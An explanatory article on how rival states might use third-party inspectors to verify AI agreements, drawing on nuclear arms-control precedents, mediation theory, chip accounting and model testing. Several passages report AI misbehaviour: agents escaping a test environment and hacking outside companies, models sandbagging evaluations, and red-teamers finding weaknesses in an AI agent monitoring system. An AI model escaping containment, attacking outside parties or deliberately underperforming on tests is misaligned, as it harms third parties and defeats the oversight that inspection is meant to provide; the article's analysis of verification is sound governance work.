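# Third-party inspectors for national AI systems

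## Why rival states might want each other's AI inspected

In third-party inspection of national AI systems, a body that answers to neither of two rival states alone examines one state's AI and reports to the other on whether the first has kept an agreement. The body could be an international agency, a neutral state or even a machine. No such inspectorate exists as of December 2026, but there are proposals, some technical pilots, and decades of experience inspecting weapons, chemicals and nuclear material. Most thinking about AI inspection is based on that experience, sometimes too closely.

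### What there is to inspect

A national AI system is an AI model, plus the data centres that train and run it, that a state controls or has jurisdiction over. This includes private companies' models.

The model itself is mostly a very long list of numbers, called its *weights*. During training, computers adjust the weights over an enormous number of calculations until the model becomes good at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists three ingredients of training: data (the text or other media the model learns from), algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the specialised chips that do the calculating). After training comes fine-tuning, which shapes the model's behaviour in more detail, and then inference, which is the use of the model to do work. Deployment means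 putting the model into use, either in a data centre that serves many users or inside a device that moves around, such as a weapon.

Compute is easier for outsiders to track than the other two ingredients, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hide. Chips are physical objects that sit in large buildings and draw a lot of power. Harack and colleagues estimate that training even a middling system costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They also note that one Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips.

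### What rivals might promise

The simplest promise is that neither side will train a model using more than a set number of calculations. Another is a ban on a capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Under a softer version, neither side would put a model into wide use until it had passed agreed evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The most sweeping promise is a pause, in which both sides stop making more capable models for a time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), combine several of these in a proposed coalition, led by the US and China, that would restrict the scale of training and dangerous research while leaving current, safe applications alone.

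Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. A cap on calculations at least gives inspectors a number to check, but a ban on a capability depends on evaluations, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms lists evaluating the most advanced models as still difficult. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even proof that a model stayed under a limit doesn't show whether the limit addresses the danger.

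Some promises concern conduct that outsiders can hardly see. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after five years of serious effort.

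### Why a bare promise is weak

Suppose two states, A and B, can each hold their AI back or race ahead. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are arbitrary.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

States A and B both prefer mutual restraint, which scores 3 each, to a mutual race, which scores 1 each. But each scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to both AI companies and countries.

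The game in the table may not be quite the right one. If unrestrained AI endangers everyone, racing alone might be worth less than joint restraint. With a 2 in place of the table's 4, a state would gladly hold back if it felt sure its rival would too. It would still race if it felt unsure, because a state that holds back alone scores 0. In this milder game, good information is nearly enough to keep both states restrained. In the original game, a state that catches a cheat must also be ready to respond, which is why Harack and colleagues say that states need enforcement as well as verification (any process by which states judge whether others are keeping an agreement).

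Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too (quoted in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). According to Baker and colleagues, US and Chinese lawmakers also appear to have backed away from more ambitious AI rules for fear of falling behind.

How reliable detection must be depends on how much a state gains by cheating. In a simple model, two states face the choice in the table repeatedly, each values the next round at nine tenths of the present one, and a state that catches the other cheating races from then on. A state that cheats once gains 1 point (4 instead of 3). If it is caught, it loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3), and these losses add up to 18 after discounting. Honesty is therefore the better choice if the chance of detection is above 1 in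 18. If racing alone brought a decisive military lead, worth 20 points instead of 4, the gain from cheating would be 17, and the chance of detection would have to be above 17 in 18.

According to Harack and colleagues, states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. Few governments would be that unconcerned about a rival's secret lead in AI.

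### Who inspects whom

Inspection involves three parties: the *inspected state*, whose AI systems are examined; the *relying state*, the rival that acts on the result; and the *third-party inspector*, which examines the systems and answers to neither rival alone. In most worthwhile agreements, each rival would be both an inspected state and a relying state, since each wants to see what the other is doing.

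The technical literature usually has only two roles, the *Prover* and the *Verifier*, terms that come from computer security. The Prover is the inspected state, which tries to show that it is keeping the agreement, and the Verifier weighs the evidence. Baker and colleagues use "Verifier" for either a government body or a third party, so it can mean either the state relying on the inspection or the inspector. When a third party does the inspecting, the relying state also has to decide whether to believe the inspector.

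Harack and colleagues also assume that the Prover is a covert adversary, cryptographers' term for a party that follows the rules only when breaking them might get it caught. An inspector therefore has to plan for states that want to demonstrate compliance while looking for ways around it.

A state could inspect its rival's AI itself. The essay *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory for two decades and X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. A third party becomes attractive when a state would accept inspection of its AI, but not by its rival's own people.

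### Transparency against security

A state might refuse inspection even if it is not cheating, because inspectors may learn more than whether it is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, make this problem central to their explanation. They think fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why arms control is rare, since a state can always dispel that fear by letting the other side in.

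In one model of arms control, one state may arm while a rival watches. If the first state opens itself to monitoring, the rival is more likely to detect cheating, but its prospects in a war may also improve. This is called the *transparency-security trade-off*. A deal works only if monitoring makes detection likely enough to deter cheating without giving the rival too large a military advantage. Sometimes no level of openness does both, so no deal is possible, however much the two sides would save from one.

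Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three cases. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count from outside. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor by itself. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, such as hawks who block treaties. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks can block treaties only because neither government will accept monitoring strict enough to satisfy them.

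The trade-off is even sharper for AI, mainly because of the weights. Seeing a warhead doesn't give an inspector a warhead, but anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and can run it or build on it. The location of AI chips is also sensitive, and Harack and colleagues expect armed forces that depend on the chips to resist telling a rival where all of them are.

Satellite images show roughly how big a data centre is but little about what it is computing, and the same chips can train a medical model or a military one. AI is a strong case of *dual-use* technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the resulting dilemma, in which states want to limit costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses.

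Harack and colleagues place Vaynman and Volpe among those who judged the verification of AI politically infeasible, and object that such work left out privacy-preserving technology. The trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets gets worse as an inspection reveals more unrelated information, so a method that showed only compliance might avoid it. This is the best argument for optimism, but it depends on equipment that nobody has yet built at scale. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious work.

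### Proving that something did not happen

A cap, a ban and a pause are all promises that something will not happen, which is much harder to show than the opposite. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. To prove that it lacks the capability, it has to gather many kinds of evidence and hope they are convincing. It can explain in detail what one research team is doing, but it will struggle to show that no other team exists.

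Inspectors have partial remedies. They can check the inspected state's declaration of its sites and activities for gaps and contradictions. They can also count chips, since the supply is finite. If a state has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for the work of 950,000, then at most 50,000 are doing something else. This calculation fails if the state has a secret stock of chips, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking the declared ones. States can also draw conclusions from a refusal to cooperate. In nuclear non-proliferation, they may presume that a party that refuses is breaking the rules.

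### Two kinds of nuclear check

Writers on AI often compare it to nuclear weapons. Panda and McKeon (2026), who both come from nuclear weapons policy, complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that these writers don't distinguish between two different practices.

In the first practice, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, mainly by trying to detect in good time any diversion of material that could go into a weapon. Panda and McKeon call this *intra-state* verification. The second, *inter-state* verification, is arms control proper, in which the parties check that each is observing the agreed limits. It can be very intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the sensors that detect nuclear tests.

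A cap on training that the United States and China both accepted would be a bargain between rivals, like the one behind the missile-factory inspections. The rivals' own people carried out those inspections. The IAEA, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, does a different job. A third-party inspector for AI rivals would have to combine features of both. Panda and McKeon write that technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification, but the main obstacles have been political, and they expect the same with AI.

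### Why the question became pressing in 2026

The UN science brief *Verification of Frontier AI Models* (June 2025) already treated confidential verification as a way to lower the risk of an AI arms race. In 2026 the models' behaviour changed, and then so did the mood of the people building them.

Axios reports that in April the AI company Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, according to Axios, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that its AI wrote more than 80% of its internal code. Axios also reports that on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies.

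A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,324 signatures by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning the use of AI to do AI research (text reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, the same problem as in the two-state choice. Outside experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify that a slowdown is really happening.

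Some readers found the letter too mild. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, found it vague, because "pacing" could cover many policies, and thought its claims had little support. IFP still backs preparation. It warns that without verification precise enough to single out the dangerous activities, an agreement to pace AI could in practice become an agreement to stop it.

In September, a group of state lawmakers wrote a letter urging the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). The same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*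 (ABC News, 2026). Neither the dialogue nor the channel gives anyone a right to inspect AI systems.

Researchers are a little further along than governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper published in November by Chinese and Western scholars, sets out approaches that the two countries might develop together, but cautions that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing. By what IFP calls optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and no organisation is responsible for making the technology ready for use.

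## What makes a third party trusted by both sides

Even if the technology for checking AI systems were ready, two governments would still have to decide whether to trust its operator, and they would have different worries.

### Two beliefs and a skill

The state relying on an inspection has to believe that the inspector's report is true, and the inspected state has to believe that its secrets are safe with the inspector. An inspector can earn one of these beliefs without earning the other. Under an agreement that binds both rivals, each government is in both positions and needs to hold both beliefs.

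According to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), co-written by a former Soviet and Russian treaty negotiator, the inspecting party wants enough information to be sure that the other side is meeting its obligations and that nobody has fooled its instruments with a fake. The host wants the inspectors to learn only what the check requires. An *information barrier*, a device that measures something secret and shows only an agreed yes-or-no result, protects the host. *Authentication*, which means confirming that the instruments are genuine and the readings haven't been altered, protects the inspecting party.

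The two safeguards conflict, because the more a barrier hides, the harder it is to tell whether the box is measuring anything or just switching on a green light. Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such a system for plutonium from weapons stocks under the Trilateral Initiative, but it never went into service. Mayhew and colleagues blame a loss of political momentum and unresolved questions about authenticating the equipment.

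An inspector also needs to be competent, because an honest and discreet inspector who cannot find violations is of little use. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors concentrated on the nuclear material that states had declared, and they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. This was partly because the agency lacked legal powers, which its members later widened, but a state relying on its inspections would still have been misled. AI inspectors are more likely to lack skill. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and estimates that senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

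An inspector can have any one of these qualities without the other two. A panel of retired diplomats might be honest but unable to follow training code and careless about securing their laptops. A sealed machine that always reported compliance would leak nothing, but its reports would be worthless. A team from a competing AI company could probably find a violation faster than anyone, but it would have a motive to invent one and to steal whatever information it saw.

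A later inspection can correct a false report, but nobody can take back a leaked copy of a model's weights, so even a small risk of a leak on each visit adds up. If each visit carried an independent 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak over fifty visits would be about 40%.

### Who could do the inspecting

The simplest arrangement is for the rivals to inspect each other, which the arms control literature calls *party-on-party* inspection. Each state gets its reports from its own inspectors, so it has little reason to doubt them. It also has to admit its rival's inspectors, and protects itself with strict rules. Mayhew and colleagues describe the principle behind inspection protocols as forbidding everything the text does not explicitly allow.

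States can also give the task to an existing body or create a new one by treaty. The IAEA dates from 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, later gave it the job of checking states that had promised not to build nuclear weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests created the CTBTO, although that treaty has yet to enter into force. An existing body brings staff, laboratories and a reputation, but it earned that reputation doing different work. Mayhew and colleagues see an advantage in a purpose-built body because its staff and members can take up any problem that arises under the treaty, while many questions about the Non-Proliferation Treaty go to its member states' review meetings and are outside the IAEA's remit.

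Rivals can also set up a joint body, as Argentina and Brazil did. Both had advanced nuclear programmes, which they began to open to each other in the 1980s. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International dates the start of reciprocal inspections to a joint declaration in November 1990. The next year they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) to verify that all nuclear material in both countries stays in peaceful use.

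*Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024), written from inside the agency, explains how it works. Each country supplies about 50 inspectors, who are not permanent staff. Inspectors from one country check facilities in the other. They audit records, count and weigh material, take samples and replace seals, then write a report with their own judgement of any discrepancy. ABACC's permanent technical staff evaluate the report a second time and notify the national authority concerned. If a discrepancy remains unexplained, the staff can take it to ABACC's Commission, the policy-making body through which the two governments run the agency. The Commission informs both countries if one has broken its commitments. In 2023 the agency carried out about 167 inspections and visits across 76 facilities.

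ABACC answers to neither country alone, so in that sense it is a third party. ABACC stresses that it reaches independent technical conclusions, and Gonzalez and colleagues warn against mistaking it for a "binational safeguards authority". NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, nevertheless calls it a binational safeguards agency, and the label is partly accurate. Argentina can believe a report on Brazil because Argentines carried out the inspection, which is also why party-on-party inspection works. The joint staff add a second check and a routine for handling disputes, but Argentine inspectors still see Brazil's secrets.

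To the rest of the world, ABACC is hardly a third party, because Argentina and Brazil run it and could in principle cover for each other. Under an agreement in force since 1994, the IAEA therefore applies its own safeguards in both countries and checks ABACC's findings with independent measurements. Other countries would probably demand similar outside checks on a joint US–Chinese body for AI.

ABACC's record is better evidence that a joint body can preserve trust than that it can create it. The agency says it grew out of trust-building that began with a cooperation agreement in 1980, a decade before the inspections.

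### Who has inspected whom

The broadest evidence on the choice of inspector comes from Uppsala University in Sweden, where a working group has built a database of arms control agreements made since 1817, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. In April 2026 the centre invited about 60 people, from arms control professionals to graduate students, to spend two days discussing what the data might mean for AI.

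Two of the teams studied the same 99 mechanisms (treaty provisions for checking compliance), dating from 1959 to 2015. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that the parties checked each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, but in only 53% of those in multilateral agreements. A body created by the treaty did the checking in another 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside body did it in 21%. Chennery and colleagues count 31 agreements behind the 99 mechanisms, while Leklem and Maheshwari count 33, but both teams find that an institution did the inspecting in about 5% of bilateral mechanisms and 47% of multilateral ones.

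Institutions ran only 21% of all mechanisms in the data but were responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge verifications (69%). In a *challenge inspection*, inspectors go at short notice to a place that another party has named as suspicious.

These counts show what treaties provided for, not how often anyone used a provision or whether it caught cheating. Leklem and Maheshwari note that states have historically not invoked formal challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspect, and in an AI agreement between the United States and China the suspect would itself be a great power. American and Soviet or Russian negotiators also built each treaty on the last, so the 61 bilateral mechanisms can include the same successful design several times.

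### Whether two rivals need anyone else

If nearly every bilateral deal managed without an outside inspector, perhaps the United States and China could too. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), by another team from the April event, adds support for this argument. It scores agreements from 0 to 100 on how demanding their verification was, using six features such as the number of checks, how deep inspectors could go and whether the other side could refuse them. The three highest-scoring agreements were treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons (58.7), its successor New START (56.8) and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.7). The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the IAEA inspected, came fourth with 48.8. The paper attributes the top scores to symmetry, since each superpower had as much reason and ability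 as the other to insist on rigorous checks.

But the superpowers were mostly counting large objects. Mayhew and colleagues point out that the superpowers' treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and covered warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. A model's weights are more like the inside of a warhead, because inspecting them directly exposes the secret. The Trilateral Initiative dealt with a problem closer to this one, and there the two countries did involve the IAEA. Even so, the IAEA's inspectors would have worked behind an information barrier, so working for a neutral body was evidently not enough for them to be trusted with secrets.

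Leklem and Maheshwari argue that a neutral secretariat produces findings that are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Under both the 1987 missile treaty and New START, the only inspectors worked for the parties themselves. The 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of breaking it and their joint commission could not resolve the dispute. Russia suspended its part in New START in February 2023, which in effect ended inspections and notifications, according to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank. New START expired three years later with nothing to replace it.

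That advantage is real but limited, because a third party can help establish whether a violation took place but cannot make either government want the treaty. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal even though an outside agency was checking compliance. Mayhew and colleagues think the parties to the missile treaty could have done much better with their existing commission if they had used it early and in private.

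The number of states also matters, because two states make one pair of mutual inspectors, while ten make 45 and twenty make 190. Chennery and colleagues suggest starting with bilateral arrangements for overseeing AI labs while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate.

When only two rivals are involved, their need for an outside inspector depends on what they have agreed to check. They could probably count buildings and chips themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles. Each would most want an outsider, instead of the rival, to carry out checks that come near its model weights.

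### What a little doubt costs

A hypothetical example shows how much the relying state's trust is worth. Suppose the state thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. The inspector catches a cheat 90% of the time and wrongly accuses an honest state 5% of the time.

In 1,000 such cases, the rival would be cheating in 200, and the inspector would wrongly clear 20 of those. The rival would be honest in the other 800, and the inspector would clear 760. So 20 of the 780 clean reports would be wrong, which makes the chance of cheating after a clean report 2.6%. The inspector would also report 220 violations, of which 180 would be real, so the chance of cheating after a reported violation is 82%.

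An inspector might also report "clean" whatever the evidence, because one side has captured it or because it wants to keep the agreement alive. If there is a 10% chance of this, the inspector clears, on average, 38 of the 200 cheats and 764 of the 800 honest states, and the chance that a state it clears is cheating rises to 4.7%. An inspector could instead be biased the other way and always report a violation.

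| Chance that the inspector ignores the evidence | Chance of cheating after "clean", if such an inspector always says "clean" | Chance of cheating after "violation", if such an inspector always says "violation" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 82% |
| 10% | 4.7% | 61% |
| 50% | 12.4% | 31% |

Better equipment does not remove doubt about the inspector. If the instruments caught every cheat but there were still a 10% chance that the inspector would approve anything, a clean report would leave a 2.6% chance of cheating. That is about the same as with a fully trusted inspector who misses one cheat in ten.

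Whether the difference between 2.6% and 4.7% matters depends on the stakes. Take the milder of the two games described earlier, in which joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 2 and a mutual race 1, but suppose that holding back while the rival races is worth −20 to a state. If *c* is the chance that the rival is cheating, holding back is worth 3(1 − *c*) − 20*c* and racing is worth 2(1 − *c*) + *c*, so holding back is better only when *c* is below 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. A clean report from a fully trusted inspector leaves *c* at 2.6%, which is low enough to keep this state in the agreement, but the same report from an inspector it doubts by 10% leaves *c* at 4.7%, slightly above the threshold.

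A relying state that doubts an inspector can still give full weight to a report that goes against the inspector's suspected bias. If the state suspects that the inspector always reports "clean", and the inspector then reports a violation, the chance of cheating is still 82%, because an inspector that ignored the evidence would never have reported one.

### Whether the inspector must be neutral

Political scientists have debated a similar point about mediators, the outsiders who help two enemies reach a deal. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that a mediator usually needs some stake in the quarrel to be effective, contrary to the intuition that a mediator should have none.

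In Kydd's model, a mediator knows something about how willing each side is to fight, and may warn one side that its enemy will fight unless that side concedes. A mediator that cares only about avoiding war would give this warning whether or not it was true, because a concession prevents war either way. A mediator that favours the enemy would do the same. The warning is credible only from a mediator that shares the listener's preferences, because only that mediator could be trusted to say when the enemy was bluffing.

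Kydd illustrates this with two cases. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, warned Argentina's generals that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and the generals did not believe him. In 1999 Russia, which leaned towards Serbia, warned the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević of a NATO ground invasion, and Milošević accepted NATO's terms. Kydd acknowledges that another scholar disputes this reading of the second case.

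*The Honest Broker* (Kydd, 2005) models a mediator between two parties that are each unsure whether the other will keep its word. The mediator has some information on whether each party can be trusted to cooperate, and it gains if both cooperate and gets nothing if neither does. If it wouldn't mind seeing A cheat B, it will vouch for A whatever it knows, so B cannot rely on it, although A can still believe what it says about B. If it only wants cooperation, it will vouch for everyone, so its word is useless to both. When the parties deal with the mediator just once, both can believe it only if it would rather have no deal than see either of them cheated, which Kydd calls being *exploitation averse*.

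The two papers are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. In both, a party believes a mediator that would not want it harmed. A good mediator between two mistrustful parties is, in Kydd's phrase, "in a sense biased towards both sides".

The requirement is looser when a mediator hopes to be hired again. If nobody rehires a mediator after a party it vouched for cheats, a moderately biased mediator may stay honest to protect its future work, but a strongly biased one will not. Kydd suggests that long-serving UN mediators, or countries that specialise in peacemaking, might have this incentive. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, proposes that mediators from democracies are also more credible, because a free press is more likely to expose deceit and so they have more to lose from it.

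Abbott and Snidal (1998) argue in *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* that governments, although they guard their freedom of action, set up standing organisations because these offer centralisation and independence. In an inspectorate, centralisation would mean one staff with one set of procedures and records, so that the parties need not renegotiate each visit. Independence would mean that the staff can reach a finding without asking a member's permission. A government that would treat its rival's officers in its data centre as spies may accept the same checks from an independent organisation that it helped to found. But members can cut the organisation's budget or leave it, so its independence lasts only as long as its most important members tolerate it.

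### From mediating to inspecting

Unlike most mediators, an inspector has its own evidence, because it takes its own measurements. In the 2003 paper, Kydd observes that a mediator who merely passes on what each side says adds nothing, because a government that would bluff its enemy would bluff the mediator too. Fey and Ramsay also model mediation and find that a mediator without an independent source of information has no effect. If an inspector can show its measurements to the relying state, the inspector's private preferences hardly matter.

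An AI inspector often could not show its evidence, because the evidence might reveal a model's weights or how a company trained it. The state relying on the inspection would learn little beyond the verdict "clean" and would have to judge the inspector's character instead. The more an inspection protects secrets, the more that state must rely on the inspector's character, as it would with a mediator.

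Kydd's warning about mediators who only want peace also applies to inspectors. An agency that exists to run one treaty has no purpose if the treaty fails, so its officials may avoid making an accusation that could end the treaty. A state relying on an inspector should look for one that would rather see the agreement collapse than see either side cheat.

The argument from reputation applies less well to AI inspectors. In Kydd's model, the mediator loses its job when everyone can see that a party it vouched for has cheated. A hidden training run might stay hidden for years or forever, and the inspector would then lose nothing by issuing a false clean report. Reputation could still keep the inspector honest if the state relying on its reports had other ways to detect cheating, such as its own intelligence services.

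The mediation models also leave out secrets, which change the effects of an inspector's bias. If the inspector favoured the relying state, that state would fully believe its clean reports, since it would have no reason to cover for the inspected state. But the inspected state would expect the inspector to pass on whatever it saw, and would refuse to let it in. An inspector that favoured the inspected state would get in easily, but the relying state would doubt its clean reports.

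A joint team can solve half of this problem. If inspectors from both rivals sign the same clean report, the relying state's own people have vouched for it, but the rival's people have also seen everything the inspection revealed. Argentina and Brazil can accept that when the inspectors are weighing uranium, but two AI rivals could hardly accept it if the inspectors were able to copy model weights.

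## What an inspector would need to see

The access an inspector needs depends on what the state has promised. An inspector would have to count the chips on site to confirm that a data centre holds 10,000 of them, and would have to test a model, probably with its safeguards switched off, to confirm that it cannot help design a pathogen. Inspectors who could copy model weights would alarm any host, but many checks do not require the weights.

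Baker and colleagues assume that the inspected state first declares its large stocks of AI chips and the work it has done on them. An inspector then has to establish that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that the state has no large stock of undeclared chips. A large stock means thousands of high-end chips, and a large job uses that many for several months, so the scheme does not cover smaller users.

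A cheat can choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only one time in five, a sensible cheat would build the hidden data centre, and the chance of detection would be one in five.

### A cap on training

Inspectors can check a cap on calculations without examining a model, provided they can account for the chips' time. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm what 95% of that time was for, 10.8 million chip-hours are left unexplained. That equals 5,000 chips running for the full 90 days, which is a large job by the definition above. The accounts therefore have to be more exact for larger data centres.

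An inspector would start by accounting for the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a register of who owns AI chips and where they are. Inspectors would visit declared data centres and look for a random sample of the listed chips, and cameras would then be used to detect any chips being removed. This is technically possible today, but the government would have to let foreign inspectors in.

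The inspectors also have to find out what the chips were doing. Power meters are among the least intrusive instruments, because they show how hard the chips are working without showing the code. Scher and Thiergart think power meters alone would be easy to get around. An operator might run training 20% slower to make it look like everyday use of a finished model, and a government could tolerate the waste. The readings are more useful if an inspector has once read the code while measuring the power and can compare later readings with that known case.

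Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange a lot of data, while chips that answer text questions send very little. An operator could therefore wire its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could confirm the wiring with visits and cameras, without seeing any code. However, models that handle images or video may need more traffic than the limit allows, and a training method that needed less communication would get around it.

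Inspectors who want more certainty can repeat part of the training. The operator supplies the code, the data and versions of the model saved during training, and a computer that both sides trust re-runs randomly chosen segments. Inspectors then check whether the results match. A dishonest operator might forge the records of a run that never took place, so inspectors also need tests for forgeries. This is the most intrusive way to check a cap, because the operator's code and weights have to enter the trusted computer.

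Even the mildest of these checks reveals more than whether the state kept to the cap. A chip register shows where the state keeps its chips, although Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Logs of the chips' work could expose customers and unannounced projects.

A cheat could split a forbidden run among many small sites that inspectors ignore, or hide it in the unexplained 5%. A state could also obey the cap and still build the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent, because better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer calculations. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit could hold back a given capability indefinitely. They think verification is better suited to watching the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those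 abilities spread.

### The tested model and the deployed one

If the rivals have agreed to test models before wide use, one of them could cheat by submitting a docile version for testing and releasing a different one. To prevent this, inspectors have to confirm that the model people use is the one they tested.

The most direct way to check that a data centre is running the tested model is to compare a short digital fingerprint of the tested weights with a fingerprint of the weights running there. Inspectors have to be able to trust the computers that produce the second fingerprint, which is why Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would sign a certificate stating which model produced which output. A limited version of this already exists as open-source software. Inspectors with no access to the data centre could instead send the public service many questions and check whether the pattern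 of answers matches the tested model's.

The fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the model, and the questions show inspectors only what any customer could see. Usage records are much more sensitive because they contain private conversations and perhaps a government's own work.

The operator might recognise the inspectors' questions by their wording or by the internet address they came from, and send them to the tested model while giving everyone else a different one. Inspectors could make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts. Questioning a public service would still not reveal a model that the state never offers to the public, such as one it runs for cyberattacks. To find such a model, inspectors would have to go back to accounting for the chips.

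An inspection shows a system as it was that day, and the operator may change the model, its filters or the surrounding software the next morning. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a sound finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each finding should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and should lapse when any of them changes. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, look again after a new release or a serious accident, and leave fast-changing behaviour to automatic monitoring. For rival states, automatic monitoring would mean permanent equipment inside each other's data centres, a much larger concession than a yearly visit.

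### A capability the model should lack

Tests for a banned capability require the most access to the model, and proposals differ in how much they allow. With *query-only access*, an inspector sends the model inputs and reads the outputs, much as a customer does. With *full-model access*, the inspector can also read the weights, observe the model's internal calculations and alter the model. *Organisational access* extends to the developer, including its records, staff and other models.

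Suppose a rule bans models that can guide someone through making a nerve agent. If a model with its filters off gives an inspector working instructions, the inspector has found a violation with query-only access. A refusal or a poor answer is much harder to interpret. The model may not know the answer, it may have been trained to refuse, or the inspector may have asked badly. The model might even be *sandbagging*, which means performing worse on a test than it could.

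With full-model access, inspectors can rule out some of these explanations. They can briefly retrain the model to stop refusing, then ask again. They can also look inside it for signs that it is holding back. Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of evaluation is still young, so even perfect access to the right model might not settle whether it has a given ability. Someone may also find a better way to draw out the ability a month after the inspection.

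Full-model access also lets inspectors copy the weights, unless the test runs inside a sealed computation. The inspectors have secrets to protect too. A good set of questions about nerve agents reveals what its writers know, and a developer who saw the questions could train its model to fail them. The developer will worry that hidden questions are meant to extract its secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest reporting little more than "pass" or "fail", as an information barrier would.

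Organisational access can uncover things that no test of a single model would show, such as a second model that the developer never mentioned. In October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported that two outside testers, from METR and Redwood Research, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The work took them three weeks, during which they had access to the company's internal code and documents and interviewed about a dozen of its staff.

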